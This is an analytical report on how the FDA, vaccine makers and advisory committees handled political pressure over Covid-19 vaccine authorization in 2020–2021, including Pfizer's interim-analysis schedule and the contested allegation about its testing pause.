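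At 1,100 deaths a day in a country of 330 million, the average person's risk of dying of Covid-19 was about 1 in 300,000 per day. If 3 million people had waited eleven days longer for a vaccine that would have prevented 95 per cent of those deaths, about 100 more people would have died. If the first doses went to nursing-home residents and others with twenty times the average risk, the delay would have led to about 2,000 more deaths. This is a rough calculation, and the 3 million and the twentyfold risk are assumptions, but even a short delay can lead to many deaths when the most vulnerable people are first in the queue.

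People further back in the queue probably lost much less. For most of them, the main bottleneck was production, not approval, as The BMJ (2020) pointed out in December. An earlier authorization would have released the doses already in storage but would not have sped up production.

### The case for waiting

Marks explained that most vaccine side effects appear within two to three months. Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, can begin about six weeks after vaccination, and inflammation of the spinal cord typically appears within three months. In early October, AstraZeneca's American trial was on hold because a participant in Britain had developed a neurological illness.

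Two months of follow-up also gave a better measure of whether the vaccine worked. Soon after an injection, the body's general defences may provide some short-lived protection. The FDA wanted to count cases that occurred once the slower, more specific immune response had taken over. It also worried that an early authorization would tempt volunteers on placebo to leave the trial and get vaccinated, destroying the comparison needed for full approval.

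The rule's safety benefit was limited. About half of Pfizer's participants received the vaccine, and the rule required two months of follow-up for only half of those, or about 9,000 people. If none of the 9,000 has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 3,000. A reaction that affects one person in 100,000 would probably have gone undetected with or without the rule. Some VRBPAC members worried that two months was too short, though the panel generally endorsed the approach, according to the FDA.

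Public trust may have been the stronger reason. *Amid vaccine trials, the FDA is on trial itself* (Ko and Sonnenfeld, 2020) cited a poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, in which 62 per cent of Americans expected the FDA to give in to political pressure. In the same poll, more than half said they would refuse a free vaccine if the FDA approved it before the election, according to BioPharm International. A Morning Consult poll found that the share of adults willing to take a vaccine had fallen from 72 per cent in April to 47 per cent in September.

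A fall of 25 percentage points represents more than 60 million adults, far more than could have been vaccinated in the first weeks. If the two-month rule won back even a small fraction of them, it could easily have prevented more deaths than it caused. The polls cannot show that it did, because pollsters were asking about a vaccine that did not yet exist, and people often change their minds once their doctors and neighbours have been vaccinated. Still, the FDA had to decide in October with this evidence, which clearly favoured caution.

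### Which parts of the resistance mattered

The FDA got the criteria published and then held Pfizer to them. Holding Pfizer to them mattered more and might have happened even without publication, since Marks said repeatedly that the companies already knew what he expected. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, said on 6 October that he could think of few cases in which officials had raised so much "political dust" for so little practical effect.

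The records request was the least important factor in the publication. On 30 September, American Oversight, a watchdog group, asked three government offices for the guidelines. Marks had circulated the draft appendix the day before. The FDA replied only after publication, telling the group that the guidance "is posted", according to American Oversight (2020).

Press leaks probably helped, though they also did some harm. The Post's story on 22 September came one day before Meadows's call and Trump's attack, and may have hardened the White House's position. Azar's office had already been raising objections for a week, so the leak did not start the dispute. The leak helped mainly by making it impossible to soften the criteria quietly, which was the reason Hahn gave for refusing changes. The 5 October stories are less clearly responsible for the result because the appendix was already in preparation,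 but they may have affected when the FDA posted it and how fast the White House backed down.

The VRBPAC meeting gave the FDA a routine way to publish the criteria without White House clearance, because the agency had scheduled the public meeting before the dispute began and had to provide papers for it. The panel's members played no part in the publication and did not discuss the criteria until more than two weeks later. Without the meeting, staff could have described the criteria in a speech or a journal article, and Marks had already stated much of their content in public. But an unscheduled release would have looked more like open defiance, and Hahn might have been less willing to allow it.

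Career staff wrote the criteria, defended the two-month requirement and found the way around the hold. They also needed the support of Hahn, a political appointee who could have ordered them to stop. After the plasma episode, he had told senior scientists that he would take the White House's calls himself, to build what he called a "cocoon" around the agency. Neither the law nor the agency's design protected him from dismissal. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the approaching election protected him temporarily, since firing him in October would have been politically damaging.

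The drug industry also helped. Executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck called for the guidelines' release, as did the biotechnology industry's trade association, although some White House officials claimed privately that companies opposed the guidelines. Nine vaccine makers had already pledged not to apply for authorization without Phase 3 evidence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA's reputation, said that few people in industry would want to seem to be "pushing for a product on the president's timeline".

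Publishing the criteria made them harder to abandon, but the contrast with hydroxychloroquine and plasma does not prove that publication protected them. The vaccines were for healthy people, large randomized trials were under way, and private companies controlled the applications. Pfizer also had no efficacy result before the election. Even if the White House had suppressed the guidance and removed Marks, the FDA would have had very little evidence on which to authorize a vaccine by 3 November.

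### The December call to Hahn

The pressure continued after the election. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. On 10 December VRBPAC voted in favour of the vaccine. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorize it.

Early the next morning, Trump called the FDA "a big, old, slow turtle" on Twitter and told Hahn to get the vaccines out. Meadows then told Hahn to submit his resignation if the agency did not act by the end of the day, according to unnamed sources in Anchorage Daily News' *White House orders FDA chief to authorize Pfizer vaccine Friday* (2020). AP's *Reports* (2020) gave a similar account from two administration officials.

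Hahn called this "an untrue representation" of the conversation, and repeated his denial the next day in ABC News' *FDA Commissioner Hahn denies reports he was threatened with firing* (2020). He was less firm in his later testimony to the subcommittee, saying that Meadows had been "very demonstrative" and had made an unfinished remark that could have been about Hahn's job. When Hahn asked what he meant, Meadows hung up.

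The FDA had planned to authorize the vaccine on Saturday morning but did so on Friday night. By then Pfizer had met the published criteria and the committee had voted, so the White House could only speed up the paperwork. A person familiar with the distribution plans told the Post that signing earlier was not expected to get doses to vaccination sites any sooner.

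## The vaccine makers' pledge and Pfizer's trial schedule

On 8 September 2020, four weeks before the FDA published its vaccine criteria, the chief executives of nine drug companies promised not to seek authorization for a Covid-19 vaccine until a large trial had shown that it worked. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. A week earlier, seven drug industry chief executives had published an open letter about political interference (Dyer, *Covid-19*, 2020). The pledge carried more weight than the letter because its signatories included every company from which the US government had ordered Covid-19 vaccines.

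### What the companies promised

The text, in Pfizer's *COVID 19 vaccine maker pledge*, contains four promises:

- to put the safety and well-being of vaccinated people first;
- to keep to high scientific and ethical standards in trials and manufacturing;
- to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing safety and efficacy in a Phase 3 trial that meets the requirements of regulators such as the FDA;
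- to work towards a sufficient supply and range of vaccines, including some suitable for use worldwide.

Only the promise about Phase 3 trials was specific enough for anyone to catch a company breaking it. It added almost nothing to the requirements for full approval, since the FDA already expected such a trial, but it went well beyond the statute's loose test for emergency use. A company could lawfully have applied for emergency use with antibody measurements from a few hundred volunteers, and the nine companies gave up that option.

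The pledge set no minimum efficacy or length of follow-up, and did not specify whether an early result from an unfinished trial would count. It included no monitoring of compliance and no penalty for a company that broke it. The chief executives also credited the FDA with "clear criteria" for authorization, although the agency's staff were still drafting the criteria for emergency use.

### Why rivals signed

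The companies feared that the public would refuse their vaccines. WHYY's *Coronavirus vaccine developers issue joint pledge on safety, standards* describes worries that politicians would push the FDA to approve a vaccine before testing finished, and that too few Americans would then take one. A scandal over one company's vaccine would probably have hurt the other companies too, because most people knew little about how the vaccines differed.

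Suppose one company gains 5 units by rushing out a weak vaccine, and the resulting distrust makes each of the nine companies, including that one, lose 2. The company that rushed is still 3 ahead, while the nine together are 13 behind. Each company therefore has a reason to rush, even though all of them would be better off if nobody rushed than if everyone did. A public promise solves this problem only if a company would lose more than 3 by breaking it.

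Some signatories had more to lose than others. Pfizer, Merck and Johnson & Johnson sold many other medicines, all of which depended on the goodwill of doctors and regulators. Moderna, Novavax and BioNTech had no products on the market, so they had less reputation to protect and more to gain from being first. The large companies therefore had good reason to want the small ones to sign.

Legal immunity strengthened these incentives. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the US health secretary can protect makers of emergency products from injury lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The secretary did so for Covid-19 products in March 2020. Companies normally test carefully partly because they fear being sued, so anyone who knew about the immunity had one less reason to trust them, and the pledge offered some reassurance instead. Immunity also reduced the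 legal risk of cutting corners, which gave careful companies another reason to want every competitor to make the pledge publicly.

### How Pfizer planned to look at its results

An interim analysis is a look at a trial's results before the trial ends, at a point fixed in advance. Pfizer's were due when the number of participants who had caught Covid-19 reached agreed totals, so nobody could know the dates beforehand. The company's executives were not supposed to know whether a participant had received the vaccine or a placebo. A separate team of statisticians could see this and would compare the two groups at each interim analysis.

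Pfizer's trial protocol provided for interim analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis at 164. Each extra analysis gives a poor vaccine another chance to pass by luck, so Pfizer required a stronger result when there were fewer cases. The last two columns of the table below give the chance that a vaccine would first pass at each analysis.

| Total cases | Most cases allowed among the vaccinated | Lowest efficacy that passes | If true efficacy is 60% | If true efficacy is 80% |
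|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 15% | 72% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 16% | 24% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% | 18% | 4% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% | 16% | under 1% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% | 22% | under 1% |

A vaccine with a true efficacy of 30 per cent had about a 2 per cent chance of passing at any of the five points. Pfizer's final analysis put its vaccine's efficacy at 95 per cent, and a vaccine that effective would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of passing at 32 cases.

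Outside experts criticized the plan for such an early look. They accepted that it might be statistically valid but thought 32 cases were far too few for a vaccine that billions of people might receive.

### The result that came six days after the election

In September, Pfizer still expected a conclusive result by the end of October. When none had appeared, analysts disagreed about the reason, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Infections might have been rarer among participants than expected. The delay could also have been a good sign, since cases accumulate more slowly in a trial if the vaccine is very effective. If the vaccine does nothing, about 16 of the first 32 cases come from the placebo group. If it prevents 95 per cent of cases, about 30 come from that group, so reaching 32 cases takes nearly twice as long.

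On 9 November, Pfizer announced that the vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, based on 94 cases. An efficacy that high means at most 8 of the 94 people had received the vaccine. As a company spokesperson told Castaneda, the nearest threshold in the protocol was 62.7 per cent at 92 cases, so the vaccine had passed easily.

The companies also disclosed that they had dropped the 32-case analysis after a discussion with the FDA. In *Statistical Review*, the FDA statistician Yang later listed planned interim analyses only at 62, 92 and 120 cases. This confirms the change of plan but does not show who wanted it or why.

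On the day of the announcement, William Gruber, who ran Pfizer's vaccine trials, said the companies had decided in late October that they wanted to drop the first analysis. While they discussed this with the FDA, they stopped testing participants' samples for the virus and stored them instead. Testing resumed on 4 November, the day after the election, and showed that the trial had already passed the 62-case point as well.

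By a rough calculation, Pfizer could very plausibly have had good news before the election if it had not paused testing. It counted 94 cases up to 4 November and 170 up to 14 November, an increase of about 7.6 a day. At that rate, the 32nd case occurred around 27 October and the 62nd around 31 October. Pfizer took five days to get from restarting the tests to announcing a result, so without the pause it could have announced a 32-case result around 1 November, just before the election, and a 62-case result around 5 November, just after it. Infections were rising that autumn, so cases had probably accumulated more slowly in October, which would make both dates earlier.

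The FDA's two-month follow-up rule kept Pfizer from applying for authorization until mid-November, whatever its early results showed, so the vaccine could not have been authorized before then. If the company did slow its count of trial cases, it delayed the news of the results but probably not the first injections.

### The charge that the timing was political

On the day the result came out, Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding it back. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that federal prosecutors were looking into the renewed accusation. Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020 election* traces the renewed accusation to Philip Dormitzer, a former leader of Pfizer's vaccine research who moved to GSK in 2021 and allegedly talked to colleagues there about the delay. GSK reported the remarks, and prosecutors in New York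 opened an inquiry in 2024, according to WLS-AM.

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee began its own investigation. Its chairman described GSK's account in a letter to Dormitzer (Jordan, 2025). GSK's lawyers told the committee that Dormitzer had spoken to a senior legal executive at the company three times in November 2024, within two weeks of Trump's second election victory. According to the lawyers, he said Pfizer's three most senior research leaders had decided to "deliberately slow down clinical testing" so that it would not finish before the 2020 election.

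GSK added that Dormitzer had been clear that Pfizer did not delay disclosing finished results. The alleged slowdown came earlier, before Pfizer had anything it was obliged to disclose. The committee had originally asked about something different, whether Pfizer "sat on the positive results" of its trials. GSK's version is more believable because blinding was meant to keep Pfizer's leaders from knowing the results, but they could still influence when the statisticians had enough confirmed cases to look at the results.

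Dormitzer denied the charge. He told Fierce Pharma that he and others at Pfizer did "everything we could" to reach the FDA as soon as possible, and that any other interpretation of his comments was wrong. Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, has said that the timing had nothing to do with politics, as Grayer reported in *House GOP requests records from Pfizer CEO and former executive in probe*. Jordan replied that Dormitzer's lawyer had never disputed GSK's main claims about what he said. The lawyer's letter also said that Dormitzer had no relevant documents.

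On 30 June 2025 the committee subpoenaed Dormitzer, demanding documents by 18 July and testimony on 22 July. No charge, committee report or transcript of his testimony appears to have become public since.

GSK's account is second-hand, comes from a competitor, and concerns conversations held four years after the events. It is consistent with the pause in testing, but that is weak support, because Pfizer had disclosed the pause in November 2020 and anyone who had followed the story could have interpreted it the same way.

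Pfizer also had reasonable grounds for dropping the first analysis. By late October it knew that an early success would not let it apply for authorization any sooner. Announcing a result from 32 cases would have brought more criticism from scientists, and might have tempted volunteers on placebo to leave the trial.

The pause in testing is harder to explain, because the laboratory could have kept working while the companies talked to the FDA. The most likely reason is that the 32nd confirmed case would have triggered the analysis Pfizer was trying to cancel, but the motive behind that could have been innocent or political. Pfizer may also have wanted to stay out of the last week of a bitter campaign, which would have been a political reason but not an attempt to defeat Trump. The public evidence shows that Pfizer slowed its count but not why. Internal messages from late October, the laboratory's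 records and the FDA's notes of the discussions could help distinguish these motives.

### Whether the pledge constrained anyone

None of the nine companies applied to the FDA without Phase 3 results. But they had no such results before November, and by then the FDA had published its own, stricter criteria.

Pfizer's protocol shows how little the pledge required by comparison. With 6 cases among the vaccinated and 26 on placebo, the vaccine would have narrowly passed the first interim analysis. The estimated efficacy would have been 77 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval starting at about 43 per cent. Those figures clear both of the FDA's efficacy thresholds, and Pfizer could reasonably have called the result a demonstration of efficacy in a Phase 3 trial. Without the FDA's rules on follow-up and severe cases, Pfizer might have been able to apply on the basis of 32 cases without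 breaking the pledge.

There is little sign that the pledge reassured the public either. Gallup found that the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 61 per cent in August to 50 per cent in late September. Other news was pushing the figure down. For example, Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge To Safely Develop & Deploy A COVID-19 Vaccine* notes that AstraZeneca's decision to pause its trial became public on the evening of the pledge. Willingness might have fallen further without the pledge.

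The pledge probably had more effect on what the government could ask for. Officials who wanted a vaccine before the election needed a company's trial data, which they had not needed for hydroxychloroquine. After 8 September, an official seeking an early application would have had to ask a chief executive to break a public promise made with eight competitors. Executives could also cite the pledge when answering politicians, as Pfizer did in a letter to Senator Richard Durbin, along with the FDA's June criteria and the agency's advisory committees.

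This is still a judgement about incentives. No known document shows that an official asked one of the nine companies to apply early and then gave up because of the pledge, so nobody can say that it changed a decision.

### When an industry promise holds

The pledge depended on including all the likely suppliers. If Pfizer had signed alone, the administration could have turned to Moderna, and Pfizer would have risked losing the market by keeping its word. Even one important company that didn't sign would have weakened the pledge, because that company could have had the whole reward for going first.

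The pledge also depended on outsiders being able to check the trials. Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson published their protocols later in September, although the pledge did not require this. Critics could then object to Pfizer's planned analysis at 32 cases, and the public could see in November that Pfizer had dropped it. The protocols were less useful for checking day-to-day conduct. Pfizer's public schedule was based on the number of confirmed cases, and the company had some control over how quickly it confirmed them.

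The companies also needed a regulator whose criteria they could cite. By referring to the FDA's requirements, the nine competitors avoided having to agree on a standard of their own. But if the government had lowered those requirements, that would have weakened much of the pledge. Only the commitment to a Phase 3 trial would have remained, and the companies had not defined how much of a trial that meant.

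Finally, the companies had a commercial reason to be cautious in 2020. The US government paid for the doses, but millions of healthy people still had to agree to take them, so public distrust threatened future sales. A company whose only customer is a government in a hurry would have much less of this incentive to keep its promises, and AI companies working on a secret programme might be in that position.

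## What FDA advisory committees do and how often they change a decision

When Pfizer answered a senator's questions about its vaccine in 2020, it cited the FDA's advisory committees alongside its own pledge. The committees' advice is not binding, but the agency generally follows it, as FDA (2020) noted when announcing the meeting on Pfizer's vaccine. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency acted as its drug committees had voted in nearly nine out of ten cases. It is much harder to tell how often a vote changed the agency's decision. One of the clearer examples of a vote doing so is a meeting on vaccine boosters in September 2021.

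### Who controls a VRBPAC meeting

VRBPAC, the panel that advises the FDA on vaccines, has at least fifteen voting members from fields such as immunology, virology and biostatistics. Under the FDA's December 2025 *Charter of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee*, the commissioner or a delegate picks the members and the chair for terms of up to four years. The commissioner had the same power under the earlier charter, according to a Federal Register notice. Members serve at the commissioner's discretion. Under the current charter, "good cause" for ending a term early includes "a demonstrated bias", and the charter provides no outside review of that judgement.

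The FDA can also add temporary voting members for a single meeting. When the panel considered Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, seven standing members voted alongside fourteen temporary ones and a consumer representative. The acting chair was also a temporary member. Temporary members made up half of the 1,315 participants in 88 drug committee meetings between 2017 and 2021, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Relying on temporary members weakens the main advantage of a standing panel, which is that the agency chose its members before the dispute began.

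An advisory committee can meet only when an FDA employee, the designated federal officer, calls a meeting. The officer also approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. The FDA does not have to convene a committee every year. The agency also writes the committee's questions. Under FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a chair who wants a vote on a different question should first check with FDA officials that it is appropriate.

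### Conflicts of interest

Many vaccine experts have worked for the companies that make vaccines. The FDA screens members for financial interests before each meeting. Federal law generally bars anyone with a conflict from taking part unless the agency grants a waiver, which it posts online. The agency granted two waivers for VRBPAC's October 2020 meeting and one each for its December 2020 and September 2021 meetings. The screening covers only the announced topic, which is one reason a chair cannot freely add questions.

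Members can pass the screening and still have industry ties. *Hearing Without Listening*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that developers of Covid-19 vaccines had paid tens of thousands of dollars to the epidemiologist Arnold Monto, acting chair at all three meetings. Pfizer had paid him a $3,500 consulting fee in 2018.

Patient and consumer representatives have attracted less attention. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study that found these representatives often had ties to groups funded by drug companies. At some meetings, more than half had such ties, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Study*.

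It is less clear that such ties change the outcome. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a research review, cites a study of 82 meetings on cancer drugs that found no significant link between members' financial conflicts and how the committee voted.

### From public notice to vote

The FDA must normally announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead, according to *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk*. Anyone can then send written comments. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Attitudes as Expressed in U.S. FDA Public Commentary* reports that the agency received 860 comments before its meetings on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and that most expressed concerns.

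The company and the FDA's reviewers each prepare briefing papers, which the agency posts online. The papers it posted in October 2020 contained the blocked vaccine criteria. The Hospitalist reported that FDA staff released a largely positive review of Pfizer's vaccine two days before the meeting. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, note that meetings can also reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential.

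At the meeting, the company and FDA staff present the data, and committee members question them. Members of the public who have registered to speak share about an hour. The committee then discusses the agency's questions and usually votes if it is judging a product.

The FDA's 2008 guidance recommends that committee members vote at the same time, because earlier votes may influence later ones. Officials then read out each member's name and vote. A secret ballot would shield members from pressure, but the FDA wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. The guidance also suggests letting members explain their votes afterwards.

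### The general meeting of October 2020

The FDA's vaccine advisory committee, VRBPAC, first discussed Covid-19 vaccines on 22 October 2020, two weeks after the FDA had published its criteria. It had no application to consider and took no vote. Members settled on two months of follow-up as a minimum; many wanted more and none recommended less, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020). After that, anyone who wanted to relax the two-month minimum would have had to contradict the agency's own advisers.

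Members shared the FDA's worry that trials would lose their placebo groups once a vaccine was authorized, and asked for the comparison with placebo to continue for as long as feasible. The FDA kept its two-month rule and put the issue of placebo groups on the agenda again in December.

### The Pfizer vote of December 2020

On 10 December the FDA asked the panel whether the benefits of Pfizer's vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. Seventeen members voted yes, four voted no and one abstained, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021). The FDA authorized the vaccine for that age group the next day.

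Members argued most about 16- and 17-year-olds, who faced less danger from Covid-19 and about whom there was little data. Several wanted to leave them out of the authorization. The paediatrician Cody Meissner said he did not want to oppose the whole authorization for that reason, and asked whether the panel could reword the question if members voted it down. Marion Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccines office, recommended voting on the question "as is". The consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, had suggested limiting the vaccine to health workers and nursing-home residents. Nobody took up the idea, and he voted yes.

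The meeting drew heavy criticism. POGO described Monto cutting off questions and telling one member who tried to ask two that he could have "one part only". The agenda set aside 125 minutes for discussion and voting, or less than five and a half minutes for each of the 23 people on the roster. Monto had promised that members could explain their votes, but he closed the meeting right after officials announced the result and Gruber made some final remarks. HCPLive's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 Vaccine* called this uncommon, and BioCentury's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine endorsed at shambolic advisory committee meeting* (2020) blamed poor management. An FDA spokesperson replied that the committee had reviewed the issues thoroughly over nine hours.

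Skipping the explanations was probably the worst mistake. The public knew which four members had voted no but could not tell from the vote whether they objected to the vaccine or only to giving it to teenagers. People deciding whether to be vaccinated had good reason to want to know which objection the members had.

POGO also pointed out that some of the most outspoken members from October were missing in December. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Adds New Faces To Vaccines Adcomm For Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 Review* reported that the enlarged panel would have five more members than had attended in October. The attendance lists show that five of the October members were absent and ten people were new. The newcomers do not seem to have been chosen because they favored the vaccine, since two of the ten voted no, compared with two of the twelve who attended both meetings. If the five missing members had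 all come and voted no, the vote would still have been 17 to 9 in favor of the vaccine.

Nothing in the public record suggests that the meeting changed the FDA's decision. Staff had already reviewed the vaccine favourably, and Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, presented the meeting partly as a way to build public confidence. But the scheduled date did make an earlier authorization awkward, because the agency would have had to bypass a public meeting it had already announced. President Trump said on 8 December, two days before the meeting, that authorization was "just days away" and that he was pushing the FDA hard.

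### The booster vote of September 2021

In mid-August 2021 the Biden administration announced that it planned to offer booster doses to all adults from 20 September, as Hep reported. The FDA did not receive Pfizer's application for full approval of a booster for everyone aged 16 and over until 25 August. VRBPAC met on 17 September, three days before the planned start.

Marks had threatened in 2020 to resign over a premature vaccine. This time he spoke to the panel just before the vote and pointed to Israeli data on the vaccine's declining protection, according to RAPS (2021). Participants had agreed that the FDA could ask a narrower question if the panel rejected the broad one.

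The panel did reject it, by 16 votes to 2. FDA's *Summary Minutes 167th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) gives three main concerns:

- Members were unsure how much a booster would add to the protection people already had.
- The vaccine sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, most often in males aged 16 and 17, and there was little evidence on whether a third dose would increase that risk.
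- There were no robust data on how well a booster worked against the Delta variant, which was then spreading.

The FDA then asked about emergency authorization for people aged 65 and over, and all 18 members voted yes. They also supported including people whose work put them at high risk of exposure. Axios' *FDA advisory panel recommends Pfizer boosters for those 65 and older* (2021) described the outcome as a setback for the administration's plan.

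Five days later the FDA authorized boosters for people aged 65 and over, and for younger adults at high risk because of their health, their work or where they lived. The authorization went further than the question the panel had voted on but stayed close to what members had said in discussion.

This is good evidence that a committee changed a decision. The White House had announced a broad programme, the company had applied for one, and a senior FDA official had argued for boosters. The FDA narrowed the plan only after the panel voted against it. Some of the agency's reviewers may have had similar doubts, so the FDA might have narrowed the plan anyway, but the timing makes the panel's influence the more likely explanation.

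The restriction lasted about two months. On 19 November the FDA authorized boosters for all adults without consulting VRBPAC again, saying the requests raised no questions that "would benefit from additional discussion", according to AZBio's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021), a reprint of the agency's announcement. The FDA gave the same reason when it added 16- and 17-year-olds in December, as its own *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* shows. Within three months, everyone covered by the request the panel had rejected could get a booster.

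The FDA had a reasonable case for moving quickly. Infections were rising, and some states were already telling residents to get a booster whether or not they were eligible, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The panel had also rejected full approval, which requires stronger evidence than an emergency authorization.

The case for skipping the panel was weaker. For Pfizer's booster, the FDA still relied on antibody results from the same group of about 200 adults as in September, but the number of infections and the evidence on heart inflammation had changed. The panel had cited heart inflammation as a reason to vote no, so the FDA had good reason to ask its advisers again when it had new data on that risk.

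### How often the FDA follows its committees

Daval and colleagues examined all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. VRBPAC is not one of those committees. The researchers could compare 298 votes with what the agency later did, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88 per cent. For new drugs, the result depends on when one checks:

| Outcome | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
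|---|---|---|
| FDA approved the drug after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| FDA had not approved the drug after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a later vote had replaced.

After one year, the FDA looks more cautious than its advisers. It had not yet approved 22 drugs they supported and had approved only 8 they opposed. By November 2022 it looks more lenient, with 5 supported drugs still unapproved and 20 opposed drugs on the market. This shift probably helps explain why earlier studies, including one that followed decisions for only a year, found that the FDA was usually more cautious than the committee when they disagreed.

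A no vote therefore often delayed approval rather than permanently preventing it. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. Companies may have produced better evidence in the meantime, so a late approval did not necessarily overrule the committee. But the FDA seldom asked the advisers to reconsider a drug. Only eight votes in the period were repeats, and six of those changed from no to yes.

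Other studies found broadly similar rates of agreement. The study of temporary members found 85 per cent for 2017 to 2021. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research that found 78 per cent for 2008 to 2015 and 72 per cent for new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

Committee votes and FDA decisions would sometimes agree by chance. In the data up to November 2022, committees voted yes on 71 per cent of new drugs and the FDA approved 78 per cent. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62 per cent of the time.

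The committee and the agency also read the same evidence, so they could often agree even if the committee had no influence. Suppose 80 of every 100 drugs are so clearly good or bad that any competent expert would reach the same verdict, and that the FDA ignores its advisers on the other 20 but agrees with them half the time by chance. They would then agree on 90 drugs out of 100, slightly more often than in the real data.

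Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the FDA may set up the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The third is possible because the FDA controls the committee's members and questions, but that doesn't mean the FDA does this often.

Forrest and colleagues searched more than 10,000 records for studies of which factors other than clinical evidence affect FDA approvals. They found 15, only one of which was designed to estimate the influence of committee votes. In that study, published in 2011, the political scientists Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer analysed drugs and medical devices from 1997 to 2006. They modelled the FDA's choice to consult a committee as well as its final decision and how long it took. Modelling the choice to consult matters because the products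 sent to committees are not typical. The agency tended to ask for advice when a drug was a new type, the political stakes were high or it lacked expertise.

Lavertu and Weimer found that the larger the share of members voting yes, the more likely the FDA was to approve the product and the faster it did so. This held after they controlled for other factors, such as the product's priority status. Their finding is better evidence than a simple rate of agreement, but it does not come from an experiment. A drug with excellent trial results will win more votes and is also more likely to be approved. Unless the model fully captured how good those results were, some of the apparent effect of the votes came from the trial results.

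The party in the White House made no difference to how the FDA treated committee advice in that study, but this is a weak test of political pressure, which usually concerns one product. Forrest and colleagues found no study that tested whether political pressure changes approval decisions. The 88 per cent figure covers all kinds of drug decisions, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a president wants a particular answer.

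### Fewer new drugs go to a committee

Committees also review far fewer products than they used to. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021, according to research cited by Forrest and colleagues. Daval and colleagues count 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021.

Nobody has established why the FDA consults its committees less often. Meetings take a lot of staff time, and the FDA may be relying more on its own reviewers. The pandemic disrupted the agency's work, but most meetings could have moved online. Forrest and colleagues suggest that the FDA may now consider its reputation when deciding whether to consult a committee. If it avoids asking when it expects an unwelcome answer, it will agree with its committees more often without listening to them any more closely.

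### Aducanumab and the cost of overruling a committee

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, although its advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The advisers had serious doubts about the drug's effectiveness and safety. Critics of the approval included Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard researcher and one of Daval's co-authors, who wrote a New York Times article with a colleague under the headline "The FDA Has Reached a New Low".

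In December 2022, about eighteen months after the drug was approved, a congressional inquiry described the FDA's review as "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer, Biogen.

The pressure over aducanumab does not appear to have come from elected leaders, so the case does not show how well a committee protects the FDA from them. The committee's vote did not stop the FDA from approving the drug, but overruling it damaged the agency's reputation. The vote had put the experts' objections on record before the approval, so critics did not need leaks to show that the FDA had gone against its own advisers.

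The FDA had also gone against a committee in 2016, when it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The head of the agency's drug centre overruled its own reviewers as well. She had expressed concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances.

The aducanumab affair cannot explain the fall in consultations, which began years earlier, but it might reasonably lead an official to conclude that not asking a committee is safer than asking and ignoring the answer. The FDA faced exactly that choice over boosters a few months later and did not consult a committee.

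### What a committee adds under pressure

When the FDA calls a meeting, it commits itself to a public date and gives outsiders evidence they can check. Members who disagree can say so publicly. In the simple model of a leader's choice, this makes the leader much more likely to be exposed and gives them somewhat more to lose by overruling people. A committee helps most when FDA officials want to resist political pressure and need support. It has no veto, and it can do nothing unless officials convene it.

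A committee can also support what a political leader wants. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) called the vote a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the panel met, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Such a vote gives an agency political cover for lowering its standard.

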